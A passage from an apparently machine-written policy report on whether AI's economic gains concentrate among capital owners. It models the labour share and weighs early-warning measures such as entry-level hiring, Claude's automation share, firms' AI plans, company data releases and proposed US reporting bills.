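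| Total income from capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The three assumptions nearly determine the labour share:

**proportional fall in labour share ≈ work done with AI × share automated × (1 − new tasks per task automated)**

In the substantial scenario, this is 12% × 75% × 0.75 = 6.75%, which lowers the labour share from 60% to about 56%. The model's other effects are small or nearly cancel out in the two milder scenarios. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives about 44%, slightly below the model's exact result.

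The labour share understates the shift to owners because it averages new income with old. Workers' share of the extra income, calculated from the table, is a little over a fifth in the modest scenario, about a tenth in the substantial one and almost zero in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, owners get nearly four fifths of what AI adds, but the labour share falls by only 0.6 points, a change that official statistics could easily miss.

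Income also moves between workers. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower than without AI. Because the labour of workers in other jobs becomes scarce, they together gain slightly more than cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP could restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Such a transfer would be roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, and they note that no government has made transfers on this scale in response to new technology.

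Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, as saying the scenarios "are not predetermined". They start from a rough estimate that AI performed or assisted about 1.4% of work in mid-2026, based on Anthropic's observed exposure and the Census Bureau's survey of firms. Reaching 12% by 2030 would take more than an eightfold increase. The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about their expectations of AI, and the typical answers implied a labour share of about 57%, close to the share in the substantial scenario.

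The split between workers and owners also depends on how easily the economy can build more capital, such as data centres. When capital is scarce, its owners can charge more. In the substantial scenario, the average wage ends up 2.1% higher than without AI, but 1.6% lower if capital is harder to build and 5.6% higher if capital is available without limit at the normal return. Anthropic's spending on expensive short-term computing suggests that computing capacity was scarce in 2026.

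The model assumes perfect competition, so no firm can earn extra profit by dominating a market. If AI helps large firms pull ahead, as it did in Babina and colleagues' data, owners could receive more than the scenarios suggest. The model also leaves out the value of using AI at home, which goes directly to users.

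## Which measures could warn early that the gains are concentrating?

No single measure can yet give a reliable early warning that the gains from AI are going to a few. Figures on pay and profits show who benefits but come out late, and the faster figures on AI use reveal little about this. The best compromise is entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI, because it changes before average pay does and the records of it are hard to manipulate. To interpret changes in hiring, researchers need to know which employers use AI, but American statistics don't yet link hiring to employers' AI use.

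### What an early warning needs

A useful measure has to change before pay and employment do, because otherwise a government could just wait for the official wage figures. It has to be published often, since a six-month lead is of little use if the figures appear once a year. It needs separate figures for groups such as income bands, age groups and small firms, because an average can rise while most groups don't gain. It must be hard for companies and governments with an interest in the result to influence. Someone also has to decide, before the figures arrive, what level counts as a warning.

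Setting the warning threshold before seeing the figures prevents people from choosing one that gives the answer they want. In the American payroll study, the employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. That increase would have triggered a warning at a threshold of three points a year but not at five.

The alarm level also has to allow for the number of measures. Suppose eight measures come out every quarter, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm each time. That makes 32 chances a year, so the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9³², or 97%. Requiring the same measure to cross its level twice in a row lowers the probability to about 20%, but delays the alarm by three months. It also doesn't help with lasting errors, such as a new labelling model that shifts every later figure.

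### Eight candidates

The table shows which factor of the benefit formula each candidate measure tracks. The lead times are rough judgements based on how each measure works, because nobody has tested most of the measures against later changes in pay.

| Measure | Factor it tracks | Likely lead over average pay | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of use between places | Share who use AI | A year or more | People in some places switch to a rival's product |
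| Share of use held by the heaviest users | Gain per user, through intensity | About a year | A few people start using agents, which use far more tokens |
| Success gap between experienced and new users | Gain per user | About a year | A wave of beginners joins, or dissatisfied users leave |
| Frontier gap between firms | Gain per user, through intensity | One to two years | Agents again, or a new definition |
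| Automation share of use | Share of the gain kept, indirectly | Six months to two years | A new product or labelling model |
| Entry-level hiring in exposed jobs | Share of the gain kept | Several months to a year | A downturn in hiring that has nothing to do with AI |
| Pass-through | Share of the gain kept | None | Employers review pay only once a year |
| Labour share | Share of the gain kept, for the whole economy | None, and often late | Ordinary swings in profits |

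Inequality of use between places is the easiest measure to calculate from company records, but it is a weak proxy for benefit. It is also unstable. Anthropic, for example, revised its forecast of how long American states would take to reach equal use from 2–5 years to 5–9 years. A provider can also change the figure by accident, for example by offering free subscriptions to students in one country.

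Token counts are the easiest measure to inflate. A firm can leave agents running overnight and move up OpenAI's ranking without producing anything useful, and a company that sells tokens has a reason to present heavy use as success. A better measure would be the share of workers who account for half of the hours saved. Lazer and colleagues found that this was about 8% of American workers. If they repeated the question every year and the share fell to 4%, the gains would be concentrating, though the figures would still rest on workers' own estimates.

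The success gap between early and newer users could show whether early users keep an advantage, but only if a provider follows new accounts over time, including abandoned ones, and tests users on the same tasks. Even then, a user who succeeds more often in a chat doesn't necessarily earn more.

Entry-level hiring meets more of the conditions than the other measures. Payroll records arrive monthly, cover age groups and occupations, and are hard to falsify because people's wages depend on them. It is harder to tell what caused a fall in hiring. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a review for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, cites two studies of job adverts and career profiles that found the decline in jobs exposed to AI began before ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study in which firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI cut their junior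 hiring. A fall in young people's hiring should therefore count as a warning only if it is larger at firms that use AI than at similar firms that don't.

Pass-through and the labour share are the most direct measures of who gains, but they describe what has already happened. They are also hard to connect to AI because, as Highfill and Samuels point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, the American national accounts have no separate line for it. Their main model links AI to a shift towards younger and less educated workers, which conflicts with the payroll study, but the results were weaker when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

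Customers can also gain while the labour share falls. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that industries that used AI more intensively charged lower prices, partly because they spent less on labour and materials. Workers in those industries may lose while customers each gain a little. A warning based on the labour share alone would not distinguish this case from one in which owners keep all the gains.

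### Delegation to Claude: an alarm that faded

The automation share has already given something like an early warning. Anthropic published the following shares of Claude.ai conversations for 2025. In "directive" use, a person hands over a task with little back-and-forth.

| | January | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

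In August, automation overtook augmentation for the first time in the series. Anthropic thought that better models and new features were leading people to delegate whole tasks. The directive share had been rising by about 1.7 points a month and would have reached 44% by November at that pace, but it fell to 32%. Over the full ten months it rose by only half a point a month, so the rate up to August overstated the speed of the change more than threefold.

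Sampling error can't explain the reversal, because with a million conversations it would move November's figure by only about 0.1 points. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, may have encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. The new labelling model, the one-week samples and programmers' move out of the chat window may also have contributed. Nobody can now separate these causes, because Anthropic did not publish the November sample labelled by both models.

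A rule that triggered a warning when the directive share rose by ten points in a year would have triggered one in August and withdrawn it in November. A rule that required two consecutive readings above 35% would have triggered none. The second rule looks better in hindsight, but if the August rise had been real, it would have delayed the warning until Anthropic published the November data in mid-January.

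The same series can miss a real change. In November, 64% of API requests were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai. If 80 of every 100 tasks go through Claude.ai and 20 through the API, and these percentages apply to the tasks, about 38% of all tasks are directive. If 20 tasks then move from Claude.ai to the API, the overall share rises to about 45%, but neither product's own share changes, so data from Claude.ai alone would not show the increase.

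It is also unclear whether more automation means that fewer people benefit. A freelancer who hands a whole job to Claude can keep all of the gain, while an employer who automates the same job may stop hiring. The evidence is mixed. Heavy delegators in Anthropic's survey felt their skills had gained value, but young people in the payroll study fared worse mainly where automation dominates. An early warning based on the automation share would need separate figures for self-employed people and employees, which conversation logs don't provide.

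### Firms' plans compared with what they did

Firms' plans to use AI are another possible early signal. The Census Bureau's business survey (BTOS) asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares the expectations firms reported from 2023 to 2026 with actual use six months later.

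They found that AI use first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate, a pattern they call a learning curve. According to TechInformed, firms asked in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

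The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, puts the average prediction error at less than two percentage points. Only about 4% of firms used AI in late 2023, so an error of two points would have been half of that share.

A fairer test is whether firms' plans predicted AI use better than assuming no change. In 2023 they barely did. The plans overestimated growth by at least 11 points, while a forecast of no change would have been 14 points too low. The plans did much better in late 2025, when about 18% of firms used AI. They missed by about one point, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about three.

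Firms' plans to use AI also gave useful early warning of a turning point in actual use. The Economic Innovation Group notes that the share of firms expecting to use AI began rising in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its earlier trend and picked up about six months later. One turning point can't show how often expectations rise without a later rise in use.

Firms' more recent plans have underestimated their AI use. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months. By early October, 24.6% were using it. TechInformed also reports that firms in finance and professional services, where AI use is already high, underestimated how much their use would grow. If the industries that gain most also tend to underestimate their future use, a warning based on plans would come late where it matters most. Plans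 reported before the survey wording changed in November 2025 also can't be compared with use reported afterward.

Highfill and Samuels also compared firms' stated reasons for using AI in 2016 to 2018 with later changes in their industries' production. Productivity grew relatively faster where firms had often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Where firms had often wanted to automate labour, the use of capital rose, but labour's contribution to output growth didn't fall by a statistically significant amount. This is a weak test of what firms' plans mean today, because it covers an older generation of AI and broad industries. But it doesn't support treating a stated intention to automate as evidence that workers will lose.

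Even accurate plans would predict only the share of firms that use AI. The gap between the plans of large and small firms, or of high-wage and low-wage industries, would be more useful for warning about concentration, but the BEA's test suggests that industry forecasts are less reliable than the national one. More detailed data may help. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, found that output grew more strongly after 2020 in the industries and states where more workers reported using AI. The BTOS figures, which they had only by industry, showed no such pattern.

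### Use can even out while benefit does not

An early warning system needs more than usage figures, as two hypothetical groups of 100 people show. Group A might be office staff whose employers give them AI agents, and Group B might be shop and clerical staff who mostly use free chatbots.

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of A who use AI | 60% | 80% |
| Share of B who use AI | 20% | 60% |
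| Yearly gain per user in A | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Yearly gain per user in B | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Share of the gain A keeps | one half | one half |
| Share of the gain B keeps | one half | one third |
| **Benefit to A** | **$30,000** | **$120,000** |
| **Benefit to B** | **$10,000** | **$30,000** |
| Gini coefficient for users | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Gini coefficient for benefit | 0.25 | 0.30 |

By the third year, Group A's benefit has grown from three times Group B's to four times, even though the two groups' use is almost equal. A report on adoption would show rapid progress but not this wider gap. Group B is still much better off than before, since its benefit has tripled.

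Separate alarms for each factor would also fail here. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever one group is more than 2.5 times ahead on any factor. It goes off in the first year, when A has three times as many users, but not in the third. By then A has only 1.33 times as many users, 2 times the gain per user and 1.5 times the share kept, yet these multiply to a ratio of 4.

Pass-through, the share of its gain that each group keeps, decides the result here, but statisticians measure it last. If the two groups had kept equal shares of their gains in the third year, A's benefit would have been 2.67 times B's, and inequality would have fallen since the first year. A government with good data on use and time saved but none on pass-through could not tell whether inequality had risen or fallen. Even if it knew that A's share was between 1 and 1.5 times B's, it could only place the ratio of their benefits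 between 2.67 and 4.

### What AI companies publish and withhold

AI companies have the earliest data on use, and some of it is public. OpenAI releases its Signals figures with a description of its methods, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the figures with attribution (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*). Anthropic publishes data with its Economic Index reports. Updates are too irregular for an early warning. In November, Anthropic's public dashboard for the index still listed 26 June as its last update.

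The companies don't release conversations, and their regular figures don't show users' incomes, which the companies mostly don't know. OpenAI defends publishing only totals by saying "We share patterns, not people". This is a reasonable argument, since even grouped summaries can leak personal facts.

In June, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to apply for a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement. Its priority questions include who is not benefiting from AI, and why. Researchers control the design and analysis of their studies, but they must share interim findings and coordinate publication with OpenAI. The company says these requirements are meant to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and appropriate context. The terms leave open whether it could delay publication of an unwelcome result.

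Critics doubt that a company can report impartially on harm from its own product. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*, left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he told colleagues in a farewell message that the economics team risked becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reports OpenAI's reply that it had only broadened the team's scope.

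Outsiders can't settle this dispute because they can't see what a company chose not to publish. The practical risk for an early warning is that a company might stop publishing a series when the results turn bad. Goldschlag notes that a business can stop producing public statistics whenever it no longer finds them worthwhile. A company could reduce the suspicion by committing to publish the same figures on fixed dates, whatever they show.

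Data from AI's business customers have a similar problem. A working session of the American Economic Association considered what would happen if firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely shared their data, while firms with better results often did. Studies of the participating firms would then understate how likely AI is to displace workers.

### Voluntary and compulsory reporting

Several bills in the US Congress would require or encourage better reporting. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs between March 2025 and March 2026, and members have introduced more since. None had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will lapse.

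The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would let AI providers and their business customers voluntarily send the Labor Department combined figures on AI use by type of task, place and age group. The department would publish the figures in a public database without attributing any to a company, and federal agencies could not hold it against a company that declined to take part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI back the bill, according to *Budd, Warner Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact* (2026), a press release from the office of Senator Ted Budd, who sponsors the bill with Senator Mark Warner. OpenAI says the bill would give policymakers a clearer picture while protecting privacy. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also supports the bill, says lawmakers can't stop at transparency.

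The bill has gaps as an early-warning system. The data would have to be at least 91 days old, which uses up half of a six-month lead. The list of breakdowns doesn't include income or wages. Companies could not submit anything that their contracts with business customers keep confidential, so much of the use at work could be missing. The published figures would not identify companies, so a shift towards automation could mean either that people had changed their behaviour or that a company with many programmers among its users had started to take part. The Labor Department could correct for this, but outside researchers could not check the correction.

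In November 2025, Josh Hawley and Warner proposed a compulsory alternative, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reports that the bill responds partly to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, hires and unfilled posts within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*. Counting posts that firms decided not to fill is valuable because neither usage data nor unemployment figures capture them well.

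The bill's weakness is that firms would have to decide which job losses AI caused, and GovAI questions whether they can do this reliably. Suppose a company loses a large client, buys an AI system in the same month and leaves ten junior posts empty. It could honestly report ten AI-related posts or none, and might choose ten to impress investors or none to avoid bad publicity. The bill would also leave out private companies, where many young people find their first jobs.

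Another bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data on adoption. A Senate subcommittee discussed it in July, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the witnesses largely played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the figures for young workers are more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs. If that is right, the disclosure rule would miss most of the change, and the survey questions would be more useful.

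Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as one of these, and a study of who gains economically from AI might not qualify. Congress or the EU would therefore have to adapt the idea to give researchers a similar right to AI companies' data.

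Experience with the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that a right of access isn't enough. *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on online propaganda, reports that the procedure for non-public data began operating only in October 2025, and that platforms have delayed or refused requests even for public data. Researchers also have to specify the data they want without knowing what the company holds. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers need data to win funding but need funding to complete the application for data. A law that listed the exact data series each AI company had to publish would avoid much of this, although the list would need regular updates as products changed.

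### What statistical agencies could add

Statistical agencies, unlike AI companies, can connect AI use to pay and jobs for the whole population. Goldschlag recommends 11 changes, mostly to data that American agencies already collect. The table shows the ones most relevant to early warning.

| Source | Speed | Possible addition |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks, less than a month after collection | A detailed supplement on AI every year |
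| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | Monthly | Whether the firm uses AI, to compare its hires, departures and layoffs with other firms' |
| National Directory of New Hires | Employers report each hire within 20 days | A link to wage records |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | About three quarters of a year later | Each worker's occupation |
| Annual Business Survey | About two years later | Questions on AI every year instead of occasionally |

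The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from employers' unemployment insurance records, which cover millions of workers. They show hires, departures and earnings by age and industry, but not by occupation, so they can't distinguish a young programmer from a young receptionist at the same firm. The Current Population Survey records occupations, but its sample of about 65,000 households a month is too small to follow groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25. Adding occupations to the insurance records, from tax returns or employers, would remove the need to rely on a private payroll company whose clients don't represent all employers.

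Goldschlag's most useful proposal here is to link those records to the surveys in which firms report whether they use AI. Agencies could then compare young people's hiring at firms that use AI and at similar firms that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark. Matching AI companies' lists of business customers to the same records would add a measure of how intensively each firm uses AI. The agencies would hold the names under their existing confidentiality rules, which partly addresses the companies' privacy objection.

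Hiring records could also give an earlier warning. Employers report new hires within 20 days and states pass the reports on at least twice a month, so a fall in entry-level hiring could show up within about five weeks. Changes in wages would take longer to show up. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would still not prove that AI caused a difference, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

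Small groups are harder to cover. To protect confidentiality, the Census Bureau withholds about 28% of the state-level figures in BTOS, and those gaps are likely to be most common where few firms respond. Official surveys are also open to political influence. An executive order, for example, renamed AI "Super Intelligence" on the BTOS form. According to Senator Kelly's office (2026), some of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' surveys are vulnerable because they have no explicit basis in law. The AI DATA Act, which Kelly supports, would provide that legal basis. In the House, the AWARE Act would require the bureau to compile statistics on AI use at work, Traders Union reports.

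Some of the work can start before Congress acts. Washington state already requires employers to report workers' occupations with their wage records, so the Census Bureau could test the link between AI use and entry-level hiring there before other states collect the same information.
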